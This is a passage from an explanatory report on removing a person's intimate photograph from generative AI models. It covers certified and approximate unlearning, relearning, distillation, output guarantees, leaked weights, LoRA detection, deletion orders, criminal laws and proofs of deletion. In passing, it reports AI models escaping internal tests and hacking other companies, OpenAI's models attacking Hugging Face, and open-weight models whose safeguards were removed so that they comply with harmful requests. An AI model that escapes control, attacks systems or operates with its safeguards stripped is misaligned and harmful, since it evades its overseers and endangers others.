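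A second version of the method, which limits the size of the weights at every step, saved up to half the passes. But the network had only 20,000 weights, about 3.5 million times fewer than Llama 3.1 70B. The total noise grows with the number of weights, and Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method difficult to apply to large models. When they used a larger pretrained network, they unlearned data only from a small new part attached to it. On a task with 100 categories, the method took 32 passes to reach 60 per cent accuracy, only two fewer than retraining that part.

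Other certified methods address missing training data. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, by Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), replaces the original data with a similar dataset and adds more noise when the two differ more. The proof requires the developer to know how much they differ, which is difficult without the original. It also assumes a loss function with a single low point, but the loss of a deep neural network has many.

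In *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees*, Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) suggest preparing for deletion before training. The developer first trains a model on a version of the data altered to protect individuals, saves a copy, and then trains the model further on the original data. After a deletion request, the developer returns to the saved copy and trains it on the remaining original data. This worked with several kinds of model and needs much less computation than exact retraining. The deleted record still affects the model through its protected version, but the researchers argue that the method satisfies the right to be forgotten because anonymised data no longer counts as personal data.

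A certificate may also give false confidence if people test the model only with the original photograph. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) tested image classifiers with slightly altered versions of the deleted pictures. For more than 7 per cent of the deleted CIFAR-10 pictures, the unlearned model still recognised altered versions that a retrained model got wrong. They also proved that some disagreement between certified and retrained models is unavoidable. With the values of ε and δ that Koloskova and colleagues used, however, the proof guarantees only a small probability of disagreement, at most about 3 in 100,000, so the experiment is the stronger reason for concern. Hsu and colleagues reduced the problem by training the model not to recognise the altered pictures.

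### Suppressed knowledge can return

Companies with large generative models mostly rely on approximate methods, which offer no such guarantee. Many are variations on ordinary training. During training, software calculates a loss, a measure of how badly the model does on its examples, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. A gradient-based unlearning method reverses this for the material to be forgotten, for example by minimising

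L = L_retain − L_forget

One method adjusts the model's weights so that it does well on the examples to keep and badly on those to forget. A related method trains the model to give every possible answer equal probability when given the unwanted material, so that its output carries no information.

When a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers that the next layer uses. Representation-based methods train the model so that unwanted material produces meaningless numbers at certain layers, while the numbers for other material stay close to what they were. Later layers then receive little usable information about the unwanted material.

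These methods can look successful in ordinary tests even when the lost ability is easy to restore. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to do arithmetic and then tried to make it forget multiplication and division. After they used the method that evens out its guesses, the model answered only 1.3 per cent of those problems correctly but still solved 80 per cent of the additions and subtractions. A little more training quickly brought multiplication and division back. The same thing happened when they tried to make another model forget Korean.

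They also tested whether the fault lay in the particular unlearning methods. They trained one model on English and Korean and a second on English only, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost the same. Next they trained both on Korean for 500 steps, each an adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples, and the bilingual model learned much faster. A third model, trained from random weights only to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Two models can therefore behave alike even though one still contains knowledge that the other never had.

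In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) review earlier experiments on language models and report that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undid the existing safeguards. Bogen and colleagues cite an experiment in which even training on unrelated, harmless material restored abilities that researchers had tried to remove.

Compressing a model can also bring back knowledge it was made to forget, as in the experiments that Yoon and colleagues cite. This is probably because compression often rounds the weights to fewer digits, which can cancel the small changes made during unlearning. People routinely compress models to run them on home computers, so the knowledge may return without anybody trying to recover it.

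These results need care when the concern is a single photograph, because the tests usually retrain the model on the material it was supposed to forget, and anyone who could do that with the woman's photograph would already have it. Fast relearning is still evidence that a trace remained, if a model without the trace learns more slowly. Recovery through compressing the model or training it on unrelated material is the greater danger to the woman, because it could help people who have never had a copy.

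### Filtering before training and distilling afterwards

Developers can avoid much of this problem by keeping the material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with text about biology that could be misused. Their software searched each document for terms on a list and passed any document containing at least two of them to a classifier, which judged whether to remove it. The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search flagged, about 8 per cent of the main training data.

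The researchers then trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on questions about the removed subject but no worse on unrelated ones. They also resisted relearning the subject during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about it. This was over ten times as much training as models protected by the best methods applied after training could withstand.

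This is strong evidence that teaching a model something new is harder than restoring knowledge that has been suppressed. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 per cent of the 550 billion used to train each model, so the experiment does not show what would happen if somebody trained the models on far more data. The filtered models could also use the missing information when a user supplied it in the prompt. A method that disrupts the model's internal processing helped against this, but no defence the researchers tried withstood further training combined with supplied information.

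Filtering could work well for a known intimate photograph. A developer could compare every training picture with a hash list and discard the matches. It could use a looser match threshold than a social media platform would, because discarding a harmless picture from a huge dataset does little damage. But the filter would not stop the model from generating new sexual images of the woman in the photograph, which requires only a general ability to depict bodies and some way to depict her.

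A developer that has already trained a model can use distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one. Lee and colleagues first suppressed the unwanted ability in the original model, then distilled that model into a new one that started from random weights. The new model learned the behaviour it was shown but little of the suppressed knowledge, so the ability was much harder to restore with further training.

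Training a completely new model is expensive. The researchers therefore also tried damaging the old model's weights and repairing them through distillation. They calculated the damaged weights as

θ_new = (1 − α) · θ_old + α · β · N

where θ_old stands for the weights after unlearning, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model to replace. With α at zero, nothing changes. Higher values destroy more of the hidden knowledge, but also more of the useful knowledge, which the developer then has to restore.

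At its strongest setting, this distillation method resisted recovery of the unwanted material as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 per cent of the computing power that retraining used. Lee and colleagues had to label only 0.01 per cent of the training data, which is a great advantage if the unwanted material is hard to find. The comparison with retraining comes from small models with clearly separate skills, such as English and Korean. The method also improved resistance on a more realistic test of hazardous knowledge. The researchers did not test whether distillation removes a single memorised picture, and a new model could still learn the picture if the old one sometimes reproduced it.

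### Should the guarantee cover the model or its outputs?

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) argue in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* that researchers pay too much attention to whether an unlearned model resembles a retrained one. They say people care more about what a model produces than how a company trained it, and would prefer a model that was trained on their data but provably does not reveal it to one that was never trained on the data but might reveal it anyway.

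They argue that models with similar weights can behave differently. When they changed the weights of five image classifiers by at most 2 per cent, the classifiers' answers changed for 24 to 99 per cent of test images. This is a good objection to measuring success by the distance between two sets of weights. It is less convincing against the certificates described above, which limit the probability of every possible set of models, including the set of all models that reveal a particular secret.

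Even retraining a model may not prevent the unwanted output. Alkhatib and colleagues got CommonCanvas to draw the cartoon character SpongeBob, although its developers had trained it on openly licensed pictures. They also compared an ImageNet classifier with one retrained without certain pictures. On those pictures, the original was 84 per cent accurate and the retrained one 33 per cent. But when each classifier could give a set of plausible labels instead of one, the retrained classifier included the correct label almost as often as the original.

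They propose judging a model by two probabilities:

Pr_retain(acceptable output) ≥ 1 − α

Pr_forget(unacceptable output) ≥ β

The developer defines which outputs are acceptable when the model is working normally. The model must produce acceptable outputs for at least a share 1 − α of the material it should retain, and fail to produce them for at least a share β of the material it should forget. If α = 0.05 and β = 0.99, the model works normally on at least 95 per cent of the retained material and reproduces what it should have forgotten at most 1 per cent of the time. The developer can estimate both shares from a sample of test cases, without training a second model for comparison.

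The woman could understand such a promise more easily than a statement about ε and δ, but a limit of 1 per cent may not protect her from a persistent user. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of producing her photograph, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting it at least once. The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test sample, so the former partner could look for unusual prompts that work much more often. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest statistical methods that allow for some differences between test and real requests, but a determined user can keep changing tactics.

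They also acknowledge that controlling outputs may not satisfy data protection laws, which regulate how companies use personal data as well as what their models produce. They therefore want other researchers to keep working on ways to stop attackers from recovering training data from the weights.

*Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning*, by Dine and Furon (2026), shows how a guarantee about outputs can work for a classifier. Their software builds two simple statistical models, one from all the data and one that leaves out the data to forget. It then uses the difference between their predictions to correct the original classifier's answers:

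log q = log f + η · (log p_retain − log p_all) − constant

Here f and q are the classifier's probabilities before and after the correction, p_retain and p_all are the predictions of the two simple models, and η sets the strength of the correction. The constant makes the probabilities add up to one. If the simple model built without the deleted data approximates the ideal retrained classifier better than the one built with all the data, the correction will not, on average, move the answers further from that ideal. The software partly checks this condition and leaves the classifier unchanged if the check fails. Dine and Furon stress that the guarantee holds on average over many inputs and may fail for individual ones.

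The correction can run as a separate program after the classifier, or the developer can train the classifier to imitate the corrected answers. People who download the model can leave out a separate program, just as they can leave out an image generator's safety filter. If the correction is part of the weights, every new download includes it, but anyone who trains the model further can change its behaviour, and the original test results then no longer apply.

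A limit on outputs is therefore most useful when people can use the model only through the company's service. The company can then check requests, block outputs and retest the system after each update. If it publishes the weights, its promise covers only the version it tested.

### Earlier copies stay as they were

| Method | Do new downloads include the change? | What could someone with the download do? |
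|---|---|---|
| Full retraining, SISA or certified unlearning | Yes | Train the model on another copy of the photograph |
| Gradient-based or representation-based unlearning | Yes | Restore suppressed knowledge with brief further training |
| Unlearning followed by distillation | Yes | Restore the knowledge, but with much more training |
| Filtering before the first release | Yes | Supply the missing material |
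| A filter on the company's service | No | Run the model without the filter |

Suppose the company published its image generator's weights in March and replaced them in June with a version retrained without the woman's photograph. Everyone who downloads the model from then on gets the new version, but copies downloaded in March do not change, and neither do models derived from them. LoRAs made for the March version still work with it. Someone who has both versions might compare them to work out what the company removed, much as researchers identified people by comparing search results with and without a delisted page.

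Even a perfect unlearning method would not solve this problem, because it produces a new file and leaves existing copies unchanged. The *International AI Safety Report*, which O'Brien and colleagues quote, concludes that once people can download a model's weights, nobody can roll back all existing copies.

If the company had never released the weights, it could replace the model on its own servers and every user would immediately get the new version. It would still have to delete its backups and the intermediate versions saved during training. A company that plans to publish its weights can keep a photograph out of every copy only by removing it from the data before training the first version it releases.

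## Can leaked or withdrawn model weights be recalled?

A company that retrains its image generator without the woman's photograph may also want to recover the version it published in March. It can ask websites to remove the files, and it or a regulator can sometimes take legal action against someone who holds a copy.

### Files that came back

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a torrent of the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people could keep sharing the torrent, as they did with the face dataset MS-Celeb-1M after Microsoft withdrew it.

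Limiting access protects weights only if every recipient keeps them private. If 1,000 people receive the weights and each independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of passing them on, the chance that nobody does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

Microsoft's researchers published the language model WizardLM 2 in 2024 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required toxicity test. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people who had already downloaded the model uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

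In January 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, offered 221,304 adapters, which are add-on files such as LoRAs. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, estimate that about 15 per cent of them, or roughly 33,000, imitated particular people. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced a ban on models of real people and gave uploaders a short period before it removed them. It then deleted at least 50,000 such models. This exceeds the January estimate, so either people had uploaded many more by May or the two counts define these models differently.

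Users had begun copying the models before the announcement and sped up after it. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found over 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, many under generic names such as "Test model". That count is about a tenth of the number deleted, but it includes only the copies that one reporter found on one site.

Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content created without explicit consent. In July 2025 the publication Transformer sent the company links to several models that broke this rule. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that Hugging Face removed some of the models but left others up, and did not ban the accounts that had uploaded them. Only a few users seemed to have uploaded much of the collection, so banning their accounts might have achieved more than deleting the files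 one by one.

No major developer seems to have had a publicly reported leak of its weights in 2026. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes models that escaped from internal tests and hacked other companies, which is different from outsiders obtaining the weights.

The source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked that year. GitHub took down over 8,000 copies, but a rewritten version stayed available. The same could happen with a model, because anyone with the weights can use distillation to make a similar model that contains none of the original numbers.

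### Forty-one days on one message board

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a 4chan board where people request and exchange sexual images of real people. They collected 3,661 threads from 27 January to 8 March 2026, containing 80,366 posts and 49,874 image and video files. Using several classifiers and some manual checks, they identified 24,105 of the files as AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

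The posts also linked to 4,216 models that people could still download. Their publishers described 1,451 of them as sexual, including 864 LoRAs that were each made to depict a particular person. Of those LoRAs, 98.6 per cent targeted female celebrities.

Cui and colleagues studied 1,451 sexual models, 98.7 per cent of which people had shared through one public archive for models removed from other sites. Nearly all the models on the archive had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai. The original sites had deleted roughly 900 of the sexual models (63.0 per cent) at least once, but anyone could still download them. Cui and colleagues withhold the archive's name to avoid drawing attention to it.

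The researchers counted only links that still worked, so the 63 per cent is not the share of deleted models that survive. If the original sites had deleted 10,000 sexual models and all but these 900 had disappeared, deletion would have worked 91 per cent of the time, but the study would still have reported 63 per cent. The result does show that hundreds of models remained easy to find in a community that wanted them.

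Removing LoRAs of particular people would not protect everyone on the board. Although the LoRAs mostly depicted celebrities, about 56 per cent of the images and videos showed people who were not famous, and about 75 per cent of the people in requests were not famous either. These shares are approximate because the celebrity classifier was 88 per cent accurate on a test set. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to newer tools that need only one photograph, and 66.5 per cent of the videos to Wan, an open-weight model that can animate a single picture.

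*Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by a European watchdog in which seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman in response to a plain request. The woman's former partner could use such a tool without training a LoRA.

Deleting a model also doesn't stop people who know how to make another. Cui and colleagues identified 61 users who posted under a consistent name and shared at least five sexual images or videos each. These users accounted for about a fifth of the material, and 17 of them gave others practical advice, including on how to train LoRAs.

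### Why a hash list finds few altered models

An exact hash can identify copies of a weights file just as it can identify copies of a photograph. Wagner and Cetinic gave 404 Media a list of deleted Civitai models that included each file's SHA-256 hash. Hugging Face could have compared such a list with its uploads and found unchanged copies, even if they had been renamed.

An exact hash does not identify models derived from the original. Even editing a description stored in the file changes the hash, unless the host hashes only the weights.

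The same LoRA can also exist as many different files. For each layer it adapts, a LoRA stores two small tables of numbers, B and A, and the software adds their product to the layer's weights:

ΔW = B × A

Suppose B is a column containing 2 and 4, and A is a row containing 3 and 5. Their product is a table with 6 and 10 in the first row and 12 and 20 in the second. If someone doubles the numbers in B and halves those in A, the product stays the same, so the LoRA produces the same pictures. But every number in the file has changed, so its exact hash has changed too.

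A perceptual hash can identify an altered photograph because the altered copy still looks like the original. This approach is harder to apply to model weights, because a copy only has to behave like the original, and very different weights can produce the same behaviour.

Merging also makes it unclear what should count as a copy. The simplest merge is a weighted average of two models' weights:

θ_merged = (1 − w) · θ₁ + w · θ₂

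If θ₁ is a banned model and w is 0.1, most people would call the result a copy of it. At 0.9 they might not, although some of the banned model's abilities could remain. A host therefore has to choose both a similarity measure and a cut-off.

### Can a fingerprint identify a model's family?

A model fingerprint is meant to survive such changes. Some methods calculate it from the weights and others from what the model produces.

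*Fingerprints Run in the Family* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that identifies an image generator from its pictures, without access to the model or its weights. A neural network turns each picture in a set, usually of eight, into a list of numbers. The software keeps the combinations of numbers that best distinguish known generators and averages them over the set to produce a fingerprint. Averaging reduces the influence of what each picture shows and preserves traces that the generator leaves in all of them. The software then finds the known generator with the closest fingerprint or, if none is close enough, reports an unknown one.

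The researchers tested whether the software could distinguish 12 known generators from 29 unknown ones, including after compression, blurring and other processing. Its AUROC was 0.89, meaning that if one set were picked at random from each group, the software would rate the set from the unknown generator as less familiar about 89% of the time. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation 1.

How well the method traces a derivative model to its base depends on how much the derivative has been changed. It identified the right base for 551 of 576 sets of pictures (96 per cent) from merges and lightly modified models, but for only 1 of 360 sets from models heavily fine-tuned to a new style.

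Changing a single component of a model can also mislead the attribution software. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion finish with a decoder, which turns the model's internal numbers into a picture. When Chen and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 the decoder of version 2.1, the software attributed all 24 sets of pictures to version 2.1. But it still recognised pictures from three newer model families after the researchers had passed them through another family's encoder and decoder.

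*Identifying Provenance of Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Ha, Ding and colleagues) describes a way to identify the base model behind a suspect model by sending it prompts and comparing its pictures with those of possible base models. The paper reports high accuracy across seven base models and their fine-tuned versions, even after small changes to the weights. A host could run this test on any upload, but the owner of a private service might refuse to answer the prompts.

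Calculating a fingerprint from a model's weights requires the weight file, which a host already has. *SELF* (2025) describes one such fingerprint for language models. Llama 2's fingerprint stayed close to the original even after fine-tuning heavy enough to degrade the model's performance. Merging models may be harder to handle, since *CSF* (2026) warns that it can dilute or obscure the fingerprints of the source models.

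Mai and colleagues note that nobody has studied how reliable these methods are at scale, and that later work showed some earlier fingerprints for language and image models were easy to evade. Encouraging results on a few dozen models do not show how often a fingerprint would wrongly flag one of the hundreds of thousands of models on a large site.

A fingerprint could help Microsoft find lightly modified copies of WizardLM 2, because the company knows which model it wants removed. It is less useful against LoRAs of real people. Most of these LoRAs modify a few popular base models that harmless LoRAs also use, so someone who identifies a file's base model still learns little about what the file is for.

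### Screening LoRAs without making images

Hosts can instead try to work out what a LoRA does, but descriptions are unreliable. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) examined 63,288 LoRAs from a large hosting site and found detailed training records in only 21 per cent. Uploaders can also falsify or delete these records. Generating test images could create new NCII or CSAM, so two research teams looked for evidence inside the models.

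Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, combine the LoRA with its base model and feed in random noise without a prompt. An image generator normally turns such noise into a picture in many steps. The software records the numbers inside the model during these steps but never produces the picture. It repeats this with different noise and averages the results:

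Φ = (H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₘ) / m

Each H summarises the model's response to one of m noise samples. A classifier then compares Φ with the results for LoRAs whose purpose is known.

The researchers tested the method on about 1,000 LoRAs from Civitai, some harmless and some for adult sexual content. They also tested it on a small number of CSAM LoRAs that authorised organisations gave them access to.

| Base model | CSAM LoRAs tested | Found | Miss rate the test cannot rule out | Harmless LoRAs wrongly flagged |
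|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 15% | Under 1% |
| SDXL | 34 | 34 | 8% | Under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4% | 4.2% |

A perfect score on a small sample proves less than it seems to, as the fourth column shows. If the method missed a share q of such LoRAs, it would still find all n in a test with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent when q = 15 per cent and n = 18. Suriyakumar and colleagues do not claim that the method would be nearly perfect in practice.

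False alarms could be a bigger problem for a host. Suppose people upload 100,000 LoRAs for FLUX.1-dev in a month and 100 of them are made to generate CSAM. If the method finds all 100 and wrongly flags 4.2 per cent of the rest, it produces about 4,300 flags, of which roughly one in 43 is correct. Reviewers could not resolve doubtful cases by generating images.

Africa and colleagues go a step further and never run the model. They multiply B and A, which removes the difference between the two files in the earlier example, and then look for the strongest change that the LoRA makes. In a simplified case, that change has the form

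ΔW · x = γ · (a · x) · w

When a layer's input contains the cue that activates a LoRA, the LoRA adds a vector w to the picture, scaled by a strength setting. Somebody can change the trigger word or rescale the file without altering the direction of w, so the method collects w from several layers and gives it to a classifier.

The researchers used no CSAM. They trained 300 LoRAs on synthetic faces of children, youths and adults and tested whether the classifier could identify the age group. Its AUROC was 0.993. It made no confident mistakes on 627 LoRAs trained on unrelated subjects such as birds and textures. It also did fairly well on LoRAs that showed what they had learned only when prompted with a secret trigger word, scoring 0.83 overall and 0.96 for children.

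Detecting that a LoRA was trained on a child's face does not show that it was made to produce abuse images, since a parent might train one on family photographs. Africa and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not guarantee success on real CSAM LoRAs. They also had to train a separate classifier for each base model, and they withheld details of two moderately effective ways to evade the method.

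A host could not use either method to learn that a LoRA depicts the woman. Both sort LoRAs by type of content, but whether an image is NCII depends on who it shows and whether that person consented. Her former partner could train a LoRA on 20 ordinary holiday photographs of her and combine it with a general model for sexual images. Mai and colleagues point out that in such combinations, no single file needs to be an NCII generator. A host could reasonably let the LoRA through screening, and the general model contains nothing about her.

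A woman who found a LoRA with her name on it could report it to the host. Mai and colleagues describe it as an open problem to verify such a report without generating new intimate images of her. They suggest that a host might one day compare a reference photograph directly with the weights. Until then, a host could follow a simpler rule and remove any model of a private person at that person's request, whether or not the model is sexual. The host would then only need to confirm whom the model depicts, which it could do by generating an ordinary portrait.

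### Ordering a company to delete its models

Courts and regulators can act against whoever holds the weights. The FTC has ordered several companies to delete models as well as the data used to develop them. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photographs. In 2022 it required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any algorithms derived from data it had illegally collected from children. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a similar order in 2023 over facial recognition in its shops.

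An order to delete the model prevents the company from keeping the benefit of training on data it should never have used, which deleting the data alone does not do. It also removes the need to determine whether unlearning worked. A company has a stronger reason to check its training data if it would lose an expensive model than if it would only have to delete some files.

But the order binds only the company and those acting with it. Rite Aid also had to tell third parties to delete the images and anything they had developed from them. That helps when the company knows who the third parties are, but a developer that has published its weights usually doesn't know who has copies. Some developers ask people for contact details before a download, but as Mai and colleagues note, this only records who obtained the model and cannot control what they do with it. It also misses everyone who gets a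 copy from somebody else.

If the FTC ordered the company in the example to delete its image generator, the company could remove the model from its servers and its Hugging Face page, but a stranger who had downloaded the model in March would have no obligation to do anything.

### Making image generators a crime

A criminal law applies to everyone in a country, including holders who have not yet been identified. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence in England and Wales to create, possess or distribute an image generator for child sexual abuse material. Keeping a private copy of such a model can therefore be illegal even if the holder never shares an image. The Act also created an offence covering generators of non-consensual intimate images.

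Both offences depend on a generator's intended purpose rather than its capabilities. Mai and colleagues explain that the CSAM offence covers programs and services made with the intention of creating such material. An ordinary image generator may also be able to create it, so an offence based on capability alone could criminalise millions of people who downloaded a popular model for other reasons.

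Intent is hard to prove from a file of weights. Suppose police find a LoRA of the woman on her former partner's computer. Prosecutors have useful evidence if its filename describes a sexual act or the computer holds prompts for sexual images of her. They have much less if the file has a neutral name and he trained it on ordinary photographs. Mai and colleagues had found no prosecutions in England and Wales or the United States by November 2026, so nobody knows how much evidence a court will require.

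The United States has no equivalent federal offence, and state laws differ. Texas prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM or NCII. Sole intent could be difficult to prove for a system with any other use. Tennessee's law covers tools designed to create CSAM and extends to knowingly possessing them. Minnesota regulates what a service does, prohibiting the operators of websites and software from letting users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person. It exempts services that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user, which might protect the publisher of a LoRA that takes some effort to set up.

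These laws probably matter most for hosts and prolific uploaders, who are easier to find than anonymous downloaders and have more to lose. They could also lead hosts to remove a model sooner after a warning. An archive in a country without such an offence could keep offering the model, but people in England who download a CSAM generator from it would still take a legal risk.

### The argument over releasing weights

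Because recall works so poorly, many people want more checks before a model becomes available. Cui and colleagues advise hosting sites to concentrate on preventing harmful models from being published. The argument for caution applies even more strongly to developers. A company that is unsure how harmful a model might be keeps both options open by waiting, since it can release the weights later but can't undo a release.

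The consequences of a mistake also grow as models improve. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. In tests by Anthropic, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts, and in separate tests it complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed. In October, Hugging Face took down one version marketed for cyberattacks but left similar ones up.

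Supporters of open weights reply that the same freedom helps defenders and researchers. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the open-weight Chinese model GLM-5.2 helped contain the attack, according to *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026). At the time, the United States was considering a ban on open-weight models. Much of the research on memorisation and unlearning also depended on open weights. Cooper and colleagues could calculate the probability of each next word in a book only because they could run the models themselves. Outsiders often can't do this with a model that a company keeps on its own servers.

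Open weights also let smaller companies build products without depending on a few large developers. A ban in one country would leave models from elsewhere available, and China has embraced open weights, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes. People who work on these models see the dangers differently. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that it simply makes a model answer questions. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make such tools possible, said he felt "a bit torn".

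A host loses little by refusing a LoRA for making sexual images of one private person, because the file has no research or competitive value that could outweigh the harm to her. Restricting a general image generator is harder to justify, because it affects everyone who relies on the generator's many legitimate uses.

Checks on a general model can't cover everything people add to it later. Wan's developers say they filtered inappropriate material from its training data, but Cui and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned it to produce sexual content.

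A developer could also offer a new model through its own service for some months before deciding whether to publish the weights. During that time it could withdraw the model completely, and complaints from people affected by it might reveal problems that the developer's own tests had missed. Independent researchers would have to wait longer for the weights, though the developer could let a few of them study the weights earlier on its own computers, without taking a copy away.

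## Can anyone prove that every copy is gone?

Suppose the woman's former partner agrees to delete the photograph. In front of her lawyer, he deletes the file from his phone, empties the folder of recently deleted pictures and signs a statement that he has no other copy. The lawyer has seen him delete one copy, but the former partner may have another on a memory stick at home.

### Why watching a deletion proves so little

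A more careful lawyer would face the same problem:

1. Anyone who can open an ordinary file can copy it, and copying does not change the original.
2. A dishonest holder can hide a copy where the lawyer cannot look, and then do exactly what an honest holder would do.
3. The lawyer sees the same evidence in both cases.
4. Any test of that evidence therefore gives the same result in both cases. If every honest holder passes, so does every careful liar.

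If 100 people delete a photograph in front of a lawyer and 40 of them have hidden a copy, all 100 pass the test. The chance that a given person still has the photograph is therefore 40 per cent, the same as before. The procedure is still useful against people who refuse to take part or have forgotten about a backup.

The same argument applies to companies. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) points out that a company generally can't prove to a user that it has deleted her data, because it could have made secret copies. The paper mentions possible exceptions for holders with limited storage and for quantum data.

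The argument assumes that the holder could read the data before deleting it, that he has storage nobody else can inspect, and that the data is in ordinary digital form. Researchers have tried to get around the argument by removing one or another of these assumptions.

### Filling a device's entire memory

If a device has a fixed amount of memory, filling all of it leaves no room for old data. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) turns this idea into a test for cheap devices such as industrial sensors. A more powerful computer, the verifier, sends the device as many random bits as its memory can hold. The device must store them all and then send them back.

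Random bits cannot be compressed. If malicious software keeps k bits of old data, it has no room for k of the random bits and must guess them, with a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of getting them all right. Software that kept just 100 bits would guess correctly about once in 10³⁰ attempts, and a photograph usually takes up millions of bits.

The proof works only if the verifier knows exactly how much memory the device has, nobody has altered the hardware, and the device doesn't communicate with any other computer during the test. The device also needs a small read-only memory for the program that receives and returns the bits.

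The test would be slow on a modern phone. Filling 256 gigabytes over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take almost six hours, and sending everything back would take just as long. Perito and Tsudik also describe a faster version in which the device returns only a short code computed from the random bits, but its security is not unconditional. Either version would also erase everything else on the phone.

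A device could also cheat by passing the random bits to another computer that answers for it. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), all software-based methods up to 2019 relied on isolating the device to prevent this. In practice, that means jamming its signals or putting it in a metal enclosure that blocks them.

Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, time a device's replies. The verifier repeatedly asks for a randomly chosen block of memory and rejects any reply that takes too long. Signals travel at most 300 metres in a microsecond, so a reply that arrives within a microsecond of the request cannot have come from a computer more than 150 metres away.

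Random checks work better for small devices than for phones. A 100-kilobyte photograph fills a tenth of a one-megabyte memory, so 44 checks would have a 99 per cent chance of hitting a block that the photograph had displaced. A two-megabyte photograph fills less than a hundred-thousandth of a 256-gigabyte phone, so the same chance of detection would require almost 600,000 checks.

Even a perfect test covers only the device the verifier examines. The former partner could copy the photograph to his memory stick, let the lawyer wipe his phone, and copy the photograph back the next day.

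### Trusted chips and audit logs

Some computers have a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), that stores a hash of the software loading at start-up so that someone elsewhere can check what is running. As Perito and Tsudik note, the person checking has to trust the chip and the first program that runs at start-up. That person also has to trust that the approved software deletes files and has no flaw that would let someone copy them first.

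An audit log, which records each time someone opens, copies or deletes a file, has similar limits. It can show that nobody exported the photograph through the company's system, provided nobody could switch off or alter the log. But it would not record an employee photographing the screen, or a copy made before logging began.

Such evidence can be convincing if the photograph has been inside a well-controlled system since it arrived. It is much less convincing for the former partner's phone, because he controls the phone and had the photograph long before anyone asked for a log.

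### Destroying the key instead of the copies

Another approach is to encrypt a file before sharing it and later destroy the key. It then doesn't matter how many encrypted copies exist, as long as nobody has kept the key or a decrypted version.

Vanish, a system that researchers at the University of Washington presented in 2009, used this idea to make messages unreadable after a few hours. The software encrypted each message, split the key into pieces and scattered them among computers in a public file-sharing network. Those computers routinely dropped stored data after about eight hours. Once enough pieces had disappeared, nobody could rebuild the key.

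In 2010 another team showed how to defeat the system. An attacker could join the network under many false identities, save the pieces before they expired, and recover the keys to more than 99 per cent of messages.

An attacker does not need every piece to rebuild a key. If any seven of ten pieces are enough, an attacker who catches half of all pieces can rebuild about 17 per cent of the keys, and one who catches 90 per cent can rebuild almost 99 per cent.

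Vanish made deleting a message depend on deleting a key, but a key is data too, and people can copy it. Its designers also assumed that the recipient wanted the message to disappear. If the woman had sent her photograph through Vanish, her partner could have saved it while it was still readable.

### Quantum certified deletion

*Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) compares the problem to Alice lending Bob a locked safe. If Bob returns the safe without ever having had the key, Alice knows that he can no longer read what is inside. An ordinary encrypted file gives her no such assurance, because Bob can return it and keep a copy to unlock later.

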